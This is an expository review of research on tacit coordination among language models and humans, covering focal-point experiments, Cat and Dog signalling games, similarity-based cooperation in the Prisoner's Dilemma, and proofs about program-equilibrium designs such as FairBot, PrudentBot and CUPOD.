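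The models' written reasoning changed more than their choices did. Ballestero and colleagues had another model classify what the models wrote before answering. The share that appealed to what others would choose, or to a uniquely obvious answer, was 68 percentage points higher in the coordination arm than in the picking arm, while agreement between copies was only 14 points higher. With the incentive, agreement rose for twelve models, stayed the same for one, and fell for three, including Claude 4 Sonnet, which dropped from 89 to 79 percent.

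In the main experiment, the instructions described the partner only as another language model. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement in the coordination arm by just 1.7 percentage points, and telling it that its partner was a person had no statistically significant effect there. Being paired with a copy mattered much more than being told about it, since copies matched 72 percent of the time and different models 52 percent. Developers who happen to use the same model therefore get most of the benefit even if the models aren't told they are copies.

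Models can lose some of this agreement through their settings. Agreement fell when Ballestero and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and when they gave the models personas based on the human subjects' age, occupation and other traits. Developers who cannot confer may well choose different temperatures and write different background instructions.

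### Five companies' models on 75 prompts

An informal test used one reasoning model from each of five companies: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 75 short prompts and earned a point for every other model that gave the same answer, up to 4 points per prompt. GPT-5 had the highest average, 1.84, and the others averaged between 1.64 and 1.71. On average, two of these models matched on about 43 percent of the prompts. This is a little below the 52 percent for different models in the larger experiment, though the prompts were different and often vaguer.

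The models did well on concrete prompts. All five answered "Paris" for a European capital and "pond" for a minor lake, but they did not fully agree on an island or a moon. The person who ran the test had expected more agreement from models that share so much training text. One commenter thought the models would probably still beat people who had to answer quickly, but was less impressed than expected.

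The test had no version without points for matching, so it is hard to tell how much of this is coordination and how much is shared bias. Another shared answer was "Springfield". A commenter pointed out that Fairview and Midway are more common American place names, but Springfield has the reputation for being common. The models may have reasoned that other models would know this reputation, or the name may have come up first in each of them because people write about it so often. Both explanations predict the same answer. The difference matters less to a developer who only needs a match than to a researcher, but a model that matches only through bias can't adapt if the obvious answer turns out to be a bad one.

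None of these experiments asked a model for a program design. Designing a program involves more choices than naming a city, including what to check, how long to search for a proof, how large to make ε, and what to do if the check fails. Ballestero and colleagues also merged spelling variants and alternative names before counting matches, while CliqueBot treats every such difference as a mismatch. A developer who asks for "a program that earns a high payoff" has not told the model to match anything. Unless the model works out that matching matters, the picking arm is the better guide. Different models agreed 36 percent of the time in that arm, or 26 percent after thinking. Programs that models have written would be better evidence than either figure.

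### Similarity as a reason to cooperate

Shared training could also help agents cooperate even if their designs don't match. If two agents know they tend to make the same decisions, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. An agent that decides to cooperate then has reason to expect cooperation in return. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

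In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similar each model was to its partner. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent.

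Many of the models treated the score as the probability X that the partner would make the same choice. They then needed an assumption about what the partner does otherwise. Most often they assumed that it defects. With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, cooperating then earns 3X on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when X is above 1/3. A few assumed that a partner who does not make the same choice makes the opposite one. In that case, the expected payoffs are

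cooperate: 3X + 0·(1 − X) = 3X

defect: 1·X + 4·(1 − X) = 4 − 3X,

and cooperation is better only when X is above 2/3. Two models that both accept evidential reasoning can therefore still act differently on a score of 50 percent.

The remaining three models behaved differently from the six and from one another. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, and in its reasoning it tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker it could not control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 percent, where it did so in 70 percent of games, but its cooperation dropped to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every score. Each combination of model and score had only ten trials, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between never cooperating and always cooperating is too large to be sampling noise. Models that share much of their training text can evidently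 have opposite defaults on strategic questions.

The scores were also easy to misuse. Kundu and colleagues computed similarity from several kinds of test, such as moral dilemmas and science questions, and found that the choice of test hardly affected cooperation. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that were random noise. When models judged similarity themselves by reading a partner's reasoning, they consistently rated the partner as highly similar, which made cooperation more consistent. Such ratings are a poor safeguard, however. A model that cooperates because of a 90 percent score earns nothing if its partner is GPT 5.4 mini, whereas FairBot would defect against it.

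## The case that developers, languages and cultures differ in what they find obvious

A focal point has to stand out only to the people trying to match, so one that works well within a group can fail between groups. Ballestero and colleagues recruited all their human subjects in the United States, so their results don't show how an American would do with a partner from elsewhere. Jackson and Xing (2014) tested such mixed pairs in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, running online games with more than 1,000 people, most of them in India or the United States.

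*Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a press release on a study, describes a game in which two players were paid only if they chose the same one of three outcomes. One outcome paid each player 30 cents, while each of the other two paid one player 50 cents and their partner 20. Most people chose the equal split, but players in India were significantly more likely to choose an unequal one, sometimes even the one that left them with less.

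Settling for 20 cents can be sensible. Suppose a player thinks the partner will hold out for 50 cents with probability q and otherwise choose the equal split. Giving in earns 20q on average and choosing the equal split earns 30(1 − q), so giving in is better when q is above 0.6. The right choice depends on what the partner is likely to do, which players in mixed pairs misjudged. Indian players usually predicted other Indians correctly but expected Americans to play the same way, and Americans made the same mistake about Indians. Jackson said that players "would project their own culture onto the other culture". People matched significantly more often, and earned significantly more, with partners from their own population.

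### What a difference in habits costs

The agreement rate shows why mixing groups tends to hurt. Suppose members of one group choose option i with probability pᵢ and members of another with probability qᵢ. Take the average of the two rates within the groups and subtract the rate for mixed pairs. The result is

½[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²],

which is zero only if the groups have identical habits. Any difference between them makes mixed pairs match less often than same-group pairs do on average.

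Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman (2020), in *Collectivism-individualism*, provide numbers for this formula. They gave 93 students in Israel and 95 in China the same ten boards, each with two squares and some circles. Each student assigned every circle to a square and scored a point only if an unseen partner from the same university had made exactly the same assignments. Both groups matched 52 percent of the time on average, but they did well on different boards. On one symmetrical board, the Israelis matched 74 percent of the time and the Chinese 49 percent. On a board with a circle exactly halfway between the squares, the Israelis matched 34 percent of the time and the Chinese 48 percent.

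The symmetrical board offered only two answers. The Israelis' matching rate of 74 percent implies that about 85 percent of them chose the same answer, while the Chinese students split almost evenly. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that Israelis tend to treat items on the right as focal. The study did not pair students across the two countries, but given the even split among the Chinese students, an Israeli with a Chinese partner would match about half the time, however strongly the Israelis agreed among themselves.

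The students also favoured different rules. The largest cluster of Chinese students, 47 percent, prioritised assigning each circle to the nearest square. The largest Israeli cluster, 37 percent, prioritised assigning equal numbers of circles to both squares. Both rules are reasonable and many students in each country used each of them, so the countries differ only in how often students used each rule.

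People can also differ in whether they cooperate before they know anything about the others. In *Cooperation, decision time, and culture*, 1,462 people, mostly from the United States and India, played repeated games in which they could contribute to a common benefit. In the first round, American subjects were highly cooperative and decided faster when they cooperated, while most Indian subjects defected and decided faster when they defected. Once subjects had seen their neighbours fail to cooperate, a large majority of both groups defected.

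Mixing groups can also help, though. In *Coordination Within and Across Two Cultures*, Camera, Gilmore and colleagues had Chinese and American participants play a Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by taking a risk together but each has a safer option. They found that cross-cultural play can make the outcome more efficient, perhaps because a partner with different habits can lead a player to switch to the option that is better for both. This would not help developers who must choose between two equally good spellings of CliqueBot.

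### Models on questions written for people

Language models are trained on text from many cultures, so they may have learned what each finds obvious. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. Bardsley's team had asked some people to pick an answer, others to guess what a partner would pick, and others to try to give the same answer as a partner.

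Aharon and colleagues asked each model each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the answers. They tested more than 20 models, but their main analysis covers seven open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. They multiplied the agreement rate by the number of possible answers, so random picking scores about 1 whether a question has three answers or ten.

When told only to pick, the models agreed more than people did, but this advantage shrank when they had to guess or match. They stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, with the largest gaps on three of the 14. There, the models strongly favoured central options, while people used several kinds of cue. Aharon and colleagues attribute the models' failures to focal points that depend on subtle cultural context.

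More reasoning did not help and sometimes hurt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often wrote an increasingly elaborate justification and then chose the first answer on the list. The order was random, so if two players saw the same five answers in independently shuffled orders and both took the first, they would match 20 percent of the time, no better than picking at random.

Models from the same family matched substantially more often than models from different families, because their answers varied less. Telling models to choose the option most salient to humans, or to consider a list of ways an option can stand out, made little difference. Telling them to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans brought mixed groups of models up to or above human performance in both sets. The cultural knowledge was evidently already in the models, but they did not use it without the prompt. However, every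 model in the group received the same instruction, and a developer who adds it to their own model cannot be sure that the other side has done the same.

### The Cat and Dog game

The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions have answers that might stand out. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied cases where no answer does. In zero-shot coordination, independently developed agents have to work together without having practised or communicated.

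The main test is a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, chosen at random. A wall separates her from Bob, who has to name the animal. She can control a light bulb on his side, or give up some reward to remove the wall. They share all rewards.

| Player | Action | Shared reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | end the game | 1 |
| Alice | remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
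| Alice | turn the light on, or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | end the game | 0.5 |
| Bob | name the right animal | 10 |
| Bob | name the wrong animal | −10 |

If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and names it, and they earn −5 + 10 = 5 for certain. They could earn 10 by using the light, but only if they agree on what it means. "On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, so the rules don't determine which to use.

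Let c be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intended. Signalling then earns

10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10

on average, which is more than 5 only if c is above 3/4. Two strangers with no reason to prefer either meaning have a c of one half and would average zero. Removing the wall is therefore the sensible choice for Alice.

Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would play with independently produced partners and should aim for a high score with them. Many signalled anyway. In one game Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that "there is no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It then chose "light on" to mean the cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option, and turned the light on. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that "the natural convention is 'light on = dog'", and guessed wrong. Each model had a plausible argument for its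 convention and treated that argument as evidence that its partner would have reached the same convention.

Some models did not even signal consistently. Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same position and found that Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not use it to identify the animal. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, correctly removed the wall as Alice and, as Bob, ended the game when they saw only a signal.

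### New words, another language, and a copy as partner

Describing a game differently without changing its rewards should not change how a careful player acts. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with a red light and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often, and Qwen3-14B ended the game as Alice more often. Translating the whole description into German made Qwen3-14B end the game as Alice even more often. Other models, including Grok and Ministral, played badly in every version.

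Translation can also reverse a convention. Many of the models' programs for the game put the animals in alphabetical order and paired them with the two states of the light. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Two developers could therefore give their models the same rule in different languages and get opposite signals. The rule was ambiguous even in English. Some programs put "on" before "off", although "off" comes first alphabetically, and used the light being on to mean cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so the light being off meant cat.

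Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This should make signalling safer, because if a model consistently favours one convention, its copy will favour it too. Gemini 3 Pro did coordinate with itself, even without being told that its partner was a copy. But GPT-5.2, which had removed the wall in about 75 percent of cases, now did so in only about 5 percent. Otherwise it turned on the light, whichever animal it saw, and Bob can then do no better than end the game for 0.5. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had removed the wall more than 95 percent of the time, but when they saw a dog they now did so only about half the time.

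In Ballestero's experiment, being told that a partner was a copy barely raised agreement on open questions. This information helps a model only if it would give the same answer twice, and GPT-5.2 overestimated how much it could rely on doing so.

### Programs written for the same game

Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write programs that play both roles. This task is closer to submitting a program than answering a question is. In self-play, one program plays both Alice and Bob. In cross-play, the roles are played by two programs written independently, either by the same model on separate occasions or by different models. Each model wrote six programs for Cat and Dog, with the following average scores.

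| Model | Self-play | Cross-play, same model | Cross-play, different models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Any of these programs would look nearly perfect to a developer who tested it against itself. When paired with another model's program, they scored less on average than the players would get if Alice ended the game at once. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistent with themselves but did worst with other models. Claude's programs often clashed even with each other, though this is a rough estimate because six programs make only three separate pairs.

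Programs written by models generally relied on arbitrary conventions more than models did when they chose their moves one at a time. In a game where a player hints at a card by showing a related one, models playing move by move did about as well as people. Their programs did poorly because they sorted the cards alphabetically or by position and ignored what the cards had in common. This is evidence against expecting models to write compatible programs just because they can talk sensibly about coordination.

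### When the label settles the matter

If every program in Cat and Dog signals and guesses, an average of −0.51 corresponds to a c of about 0.47, meaning that different models agreed roughly half the time. That is close to the 52 percent agreement found between different models on open questions when matching is rewarded. Agreeing half the time is remarkable for a question like "name a city", which has thousands of possible answers, but no better than chance for a light with two possible meanings.

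Shared text can point to a famous city, but it gives much less guidance on whether a lit bulb stands for a cat. Another of Hayler's games, a simplified version of the card game Hanabi, shows how much difference a familiar label makes. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can reveal which by choosing action A or action C. Action B is a safe choice worth 8. Two opposite conventions are each worth 10, as in Cat and Dog. But here the labels suggest matching A with 1 and C with 2, and programs from different models averaged 9.53 with each other.

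The original version of that game has the same labels but different rewards, and only the reverse convention, A for 2 and C for 1, reliably earns 10, so a player who looks only at the rewards has one best answer. Yet cross-play between models fell to 6.48, because some programs followed the rewards and others followed alphabetical order. Models also differed when choosing between a lever with the highest reward, 1.01, and a lever marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro chose the highest reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

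A familiar label helps when it is the only thing that stands out, but it can hurt when something else stands out too, as when Ballestero's models split between "a" and "e".

### A shared written principle

Developers who cannot agree on a convention might still agree on how to treat conventions. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short "coordination-friendly definition" and put it in every model's prompt. It instructs the model to reject any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, and to test for this by checking whether a different but equivalent convention could replace a signal and whether the players could swap the roles a plan assigns to them.

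In Cat and Dog, the principle worked almost completely. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played five games in every pairing and scored exactly 5 each time. Without the principle, averages for the pairings ranged from −1 to 7. Examples of successful play from three other games produced the same wide range. The principle also improved the results for programs. Their cross-play scores between different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, and the share of games scoring zero or less fell from 51 percent to 1 percent.

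The principle lowers scores when a convention would have worked. In the Hanabi game where relying on the alphabet had worked well, scores for programs from different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, players can pay to reveal the answer once and use that round to establish what a signal means. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 with its own copy without the principle, but with the principle it revealed the answer in every round and earned exactly 50.

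Hayler and colleagues also had a model search for a better principle by proposing texts and testing them. The search produced an instruction, about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten text, to prefer actions that make sense "under several plausible partner interpretations". It did better than the handwritten text when Grok 4.1 Fast chose moves one at a time, and it modestly improved cross-play for programs written by other models.

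Results are mixed on whether stronger models, those newer than GPT-5.2, work this out on their own. The table shows how often each model removed the wall as Alice, without the principle, at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |

More reasoning helped all three models, and it helped Claude Opus 5 greatly. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model than GPT-5.2, made the safe choice far less often. GPT-5 mini, a small model, scored lower with more reasoning. Its average fell from 3.23 to 0.86 because it more often made up a convention when it reasoned for longer.

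### National model families

Hayler's results don't show the pattern one would expect if Chinese and American models had absorbed different ideas of what is obvious, which is good matching within each country and poor matching between them. Gemini and GPT-5.2, both American, disagreed about the light, with Gemini reading a lit bulb as a cat and GPT-5.2 reading it as a dog. Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, agreed with Gemini, while Ministral, from the French company Mistral, usually agreed with GPT-5.2. The programs by DeepSeek, another Chinese company, scored 0.26 with American partners' programs, which is in the middle of the range.

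The results come closer to a national split in a game where two players pick a row and a column of a grid. Judging by the averages, programs from the four American models always matched each other, while DeepSeek's matched them in five runs out of six. With the written principle added, DeepSeek's programs matched the others in only one run out of three. But DeepSeek's programs almost never matched each other under the principle either, so it is more likely that DeepSeek was inconsistent than that it had a different focal point. The comparison also includes only one Chinese model, which makes it hard to tell a national difference from one company's habits. The division between model families that Aharon and colleagues found is better supported.

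### The arbitrary parts of a program

Designing a program involves both kinds of choice. Choosing FairBot is like naming a city, because the FairBot family already has a name and papers about it. Choosing the remaining details is more like deciding what the light means.

The parameter ε can take any value above zero and up to 2/3. It has no smallest value, so developers can't match by choosing the smallest, as most models did when they had to match on a positive number. They could match on the largest, but few would want to, because it leaves a defector no worse off than a cooperator. Values below 2/3 involve a trade-off between safety and speed. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts an unconditional defector's earnings from 1.3 to 1.03 but raises the average number of nested simulations from nine to 99. Round values such as 0.1 may be mildly focal, but there are several of them.

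FairBot's maximum proof length has no natural value either. Any number above some minimum works if the computer has enough resources for the search. That minimum depends on the proof system and on how the developer encodes programs, so even two developers who both look for it can arrive at different numbers.

Wording varies the most. A German developer might call the opponent *gegner*, and a model asked twice for the same function may lay it out differently each time.

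These choices multiply. Suppose two developers' models choose the same family 52 percent of the time, borrowing the rate for open questions. Suppose also, with invented figures, that they then choose the same ε 30 percent of the time and the same text 10 percent of the time. The chance of an exact match is

0.52 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0156,

or about 1.6 percent. For programs that defect unless the texts are identical, the expected payoff is 1.03, when plain mutual defection pays 1. Even if everyone chose the same family, the chance would be only 3 percent.

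Hayler's principle would rule out CliqueBot, since another text that computes the same thing could replace the one it demands. Developers would still need to share the principle. Hayler and colleagues assume that developers can agree on it in advance, but those who cannot confer can do so only if some published version has become standard. As a precedent, a principle has one advantage over a program, which is that its exact wording matters less. The handwritten and machine-written versions both steered models away from arbitrary signals.

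The programs in Hayler's experiment also could not read each other's code, as players in a program game can. If Bob's program could run Alice's once with a cat and once with a dog, the results would show what the light means to her. Any consistent convention would then earn 10, including one that Bob's developer had never considered.

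## Which published designs cooperate with each other

Two developers' programs may cooperate even if their designs differ, because each program can examine the other before it acts. Researchers have proved what happens when most pairs of published designs meet. Nearly all of these proofs use Löb's theorem, which is used to prove that two FairBots cooperate.

### Löb's theorem

As before, □P means that Peano arithmetic proves P. Löb's theorem states that if arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P itself. With PA for Peano arithmetic and ⊢ for "proves", this is

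if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove □P → P only when it can prove P itself, even though □P → P is true for every P because arithmetic proves only true statements. When P is a contradiction, □P → P is equivalent to the claim that arithmetic is consistent, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) outline the usual proof in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. It uses a self-referential sentence Ψ, "if this sentence is provable, then P", or Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P). The proof assumes that arithmetic proves □P → P.

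1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → P has one, since it is equivalent to Ψ, and □Ψ has one, since arithmetic can check the proof of Ψ. Together they give a proof of P. Arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves □Ψ → □P.
2. Adding the assumption □P → P, arithmetic proves □Ψ → P.
3. But □Ψ → P is equivalent to Ψ, so arithmetic has now proved Ψ, and it can also prove □Ψ.
4. From □Ψ and □Ψ → P, arithmetic proves P.

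### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose two developers write FairBot separately, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A mean "the first program cooperates with the second" and B mean "the second cooperates with the first".

1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. Therefore □(A and B) → (A and B).
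4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".

Both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues prefer this argument to a shorter one that treats the two programs as identical, because it shows that the programs can differ. They can even use axioms that contradict each other. If one FairBot assumes that arithmetic is consistent and the other assumes that it is inconsistent, they still cooperate, because both systems contain the ordinary arithmetic that the four steps need. Their maximum proof lengths can also differ, as long as both are large enough.

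In several talks, Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what FairBot does against its own copy. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95 percent wrongly guessed that it defects. Most often they imagined a regress in which one program has to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on until the search reaches its limit. The self-referential sentence Ψ avoids this regress.

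### FairBot against ε-grounded FairBot

ε-grounded FairBot proves nothing about its opponent, but a similar argument works. Let P mean "FairBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot" and Q mean "ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate with FairBot".

1. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of Q, so □Q → P.
2. ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move. If FairBot cooperates, both branches lead to cooperation, so P → Q.
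3. Therefore □Q → Q.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves Q.

FairBot finds a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, so it cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot therefore does too. Oesterheld proved this in the 2022 note and explains that playing against ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy. The match needs at most one simulation because FairBot does not run its opponent.

CIMCIC has to prove even less, only that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against ε-grounded FairBot, this implication is step 2. Against an exact copy, it has the form "if P, then P". Critch and colleagues showed that CIMCIC also cooperates with FairBot, using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

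Mutual cooperation with PrudentBot is harder to achieve because PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so no such proof exists. Oesterheld therefore introduced a version of PrudentBot that requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, an adjustable threshold.

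The table shows which pairs cooperate when the proof searches are unlimited.

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | CIMCIC | PrudentBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **CliqueBot** | if the texts are identical | no | no | no | no |
| **FairBot** | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **CIMCIC** | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **PrudentBot** | no | yes | yes | yes | if θ ≤ 1 − ε |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | no | yes | yes | if θ ≤ 1 − ε | yes |

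Both programs defect in the pairs marked "no", except that ε-grounded FairBot still cooperates with CliqueBot with probability ε.

Oesterheld's Theorem 1 covers every pairing that doesn't include CliqueBot. If 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, then any two programs from FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium. They form an equilibrium because no opponent can earn more than 3 against any of the four.

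### When PrudentBot's threshold is too high

Take ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.95. ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 0.9, which falls short of the threshold, so PrudentBot defects. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability 0.1. Otherwise it simulates PrudentBot and copies the defection. The expected payoffs are

PrudentBot: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3

ε-grounded FairBot: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

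Each would have earned 3 if θ had been 0.9 or lower. Both developers chose a design published to make cooperation robust, but one developer still earns less than it would have under mutual defection.

The 2014 version of PrudentBot requires certainty (θ = 1), so it fails to cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot at any ε above zero. A developer who copies PrudentBot from the original paper gets this incompatible version. A threshold of 1/3 would work with every permitted ε, since 1 − ε is never below 1/3, and PrudentBot would still defect against CooperateBot.

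PrudentBot has another problem when its proof searches have a length limit, as they must in any program that runs. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search finds nothing. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof would also yield a proof that no arithmetic proof of about the limit's length reaches a contradiction. Nobody knows whether a proof of that fits within the limit. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, CIMCIC and its own copy if its proofs fit, and otherwise defects against all three. The problem doesn't arise against ε-grounded FairBot, because that program's move against DefectBot is easy to prove.

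Even with unlimited proofs and a stronger system that assumes arithmetic is consistent, PrudentBot sometimes fails to prove that an opponent defects against DefectBot. One such opponent is the FairBot variant P ↔ □□Q, which cooperates only if there is a proof that its opponent's cooperation is provable. Against DefectBot, the variant would cooperate only if arithmetic proved that arithmetic proves a falsehood, which never happens, so it defects. But a proof that this never happens would establish that PrudentBot's stronger system is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem that system can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore defects against the variant, the variant does too, and each earns 1, although both cooperate with FairBot.

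A developer could produce the same failure just by having an ordinary FairBot search for proofs in the stronger system. Its behaviour toward DefectBot would then also depend on whether that system is consistent, so it would fail PrudentBot's test. Filan raised this kind of problem in the interview with Oesterheld, noting that a program with too strong a proof system is hard for others to prove things about. Barasz and colleagues point out that PrudentBot can cooperate with more programs, without becoming less safe, if it uses a still stronger system for the DefectBot test. Adding one more assumption of consistency is enough for it to cooperate with the □□Q variant.

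Even a program that closely resembles FairBot can fail to cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of slower programs called WaitFairBot, whose rule includes a condition that is true but that Peano arithmetic can't prove. FairBot therefore never finds a proof that WaitFairBot cooperates, so it defects. Nobody is likely to submit WaitFairBot by accident, though.

### Designs that look cooperative but are not

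CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses FairBot's rule:

```
CUPOD(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(CUPOD) = defect: defect
    else: cooperate
```

CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Critch and colleagues say that many readers expect CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot. People who expect proof searches to fail because of a regress would also predict that CUPOD cooperates with its copy, since neither would find a proof.

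CUPOD defects against its own copy. Call this statement R. If CUPOD finds a proof of R, it defects, so □R → R. By Löb's theorem, R is provable, so each copy finds the proof and defects. Oesterheld explained the difference between FairBot and CUPOD to Filan by replacing the names of the actions with A and B. A program with the rule "if I can prove that you play A, I play A; otherwise I play B" plays A against its copy, whatever A stands for. A is cooperation in FairBot and defection in CUPOD.

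Critch and colleagues could not settle what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. They conjectured that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, and considered an argument from symmetry. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code gives CUPOD, but doesn't swap them inside the proof checker that both programs use, so the argument had a gap. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap with a proof system that treats the two actions alike. One of its axioms states that one action is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which.

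1. Swapping the two actions throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A program's search therefore succeeds exactly when the search of its swapped version does.
2. Swapping the actions in both programs thus reverses both moves.
3. But the swap turns FairBot into CUPOD and CUPOD into FairBot, so it produces the same match with the players in the opposite order. CUPOD's move must therefore be the reverse of FairBot's.
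4. One program cooperates and the other defects. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

FairBot defects even though CUPOD cooperates, because it finds no proof of that cooperation within its limit. FairBot therefore earns 4 and CUPOD earns 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof of this result in Lean. The result holds for any maximum proof length, provided that both programs have the same one, since otherwise they are not mirror images.

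A developer choosing between the two designs therefore faces these payoffs. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the developer whose program is on the left.

| | Other side submits FairBot | Other side submits CUPOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Submit FairBot** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| **Submit CUPOD** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

FairBot earns 3 more in either case. CUPOD couldn't last as a default even if everyone found it the obvious choice, because anyone who expected to face it would do better with FairBot. CUPOD is also riskier when its proof limit is too small. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates with DefectBot and earns 0, because the proof that DefectBot defects doesn't fit. FairBot with the same limit defects and earns 1.

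CUPOD and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. ε-grounded FairBot always has some chance of cooperating, so no proof exists that it defects. CUPOD therefore cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot copies that move. Testing CUPOD only against ε-grounded FairBot would give a misleadingly good result.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every program once the proof limit is large enough. Critch and colleagues, who published the design, had presented its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise and wrongly gave mutual cooperation as the answer. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. A proof that DIMCID defects would make that implication provable too, because its first half, "DIMCID cooperates", would be false. DIMCID would then find the proof of the implication and defect. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable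 that DIMCID defects, whatever the opponent does.

### When inspecting the opponent costs something

The results so far assume that inspection does not reduce a program's payoff. Suppose instead that FairBot's search reduces its payoff by a small amount c, PrudentBot's two tests reduce its payoff by 2c, and CooperateBot and DefectBot lose nothing.

Two FairBots now earn 3 − c each. A player who switches to CooperateBot still gets cooperation from the other FairBot and earns 3 without losing c, so the pair of FairBots is no longer an equilibrium, however small c is. Two CooperateBots aren't an equilibrium either, because the best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot. If each player must choose one of these four programs without randomizing, the only equilibrium for a small c is a pair of DefectBots.

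Cooperation can survive if players choose at random. Let x be the probability that the other player submits CooperateBot and z the probability of PrudentBot, with FairBot making up the rest. The expected payoffs are

CooperateBot: 3 − 3z

FairBot: 3 − c

PrudentBot: 3 + x − 2c

DefectBot: 1 + 3x.

The first three are equal when x = c and z = c/3. With c = 0.03, players submit FairBot 96 percent of the time, CooperateBot 3 percent and PrudentBot 1 percent. Each player earns 2.97 on average, and a player who switched to DefectBot would earn 1.09. PrudentBot makes up for its higher cost by exploiting the occasional CooperateBot, and this exploitation also removes the gain from skipping inspection. This mix works when c is at most 1/2.

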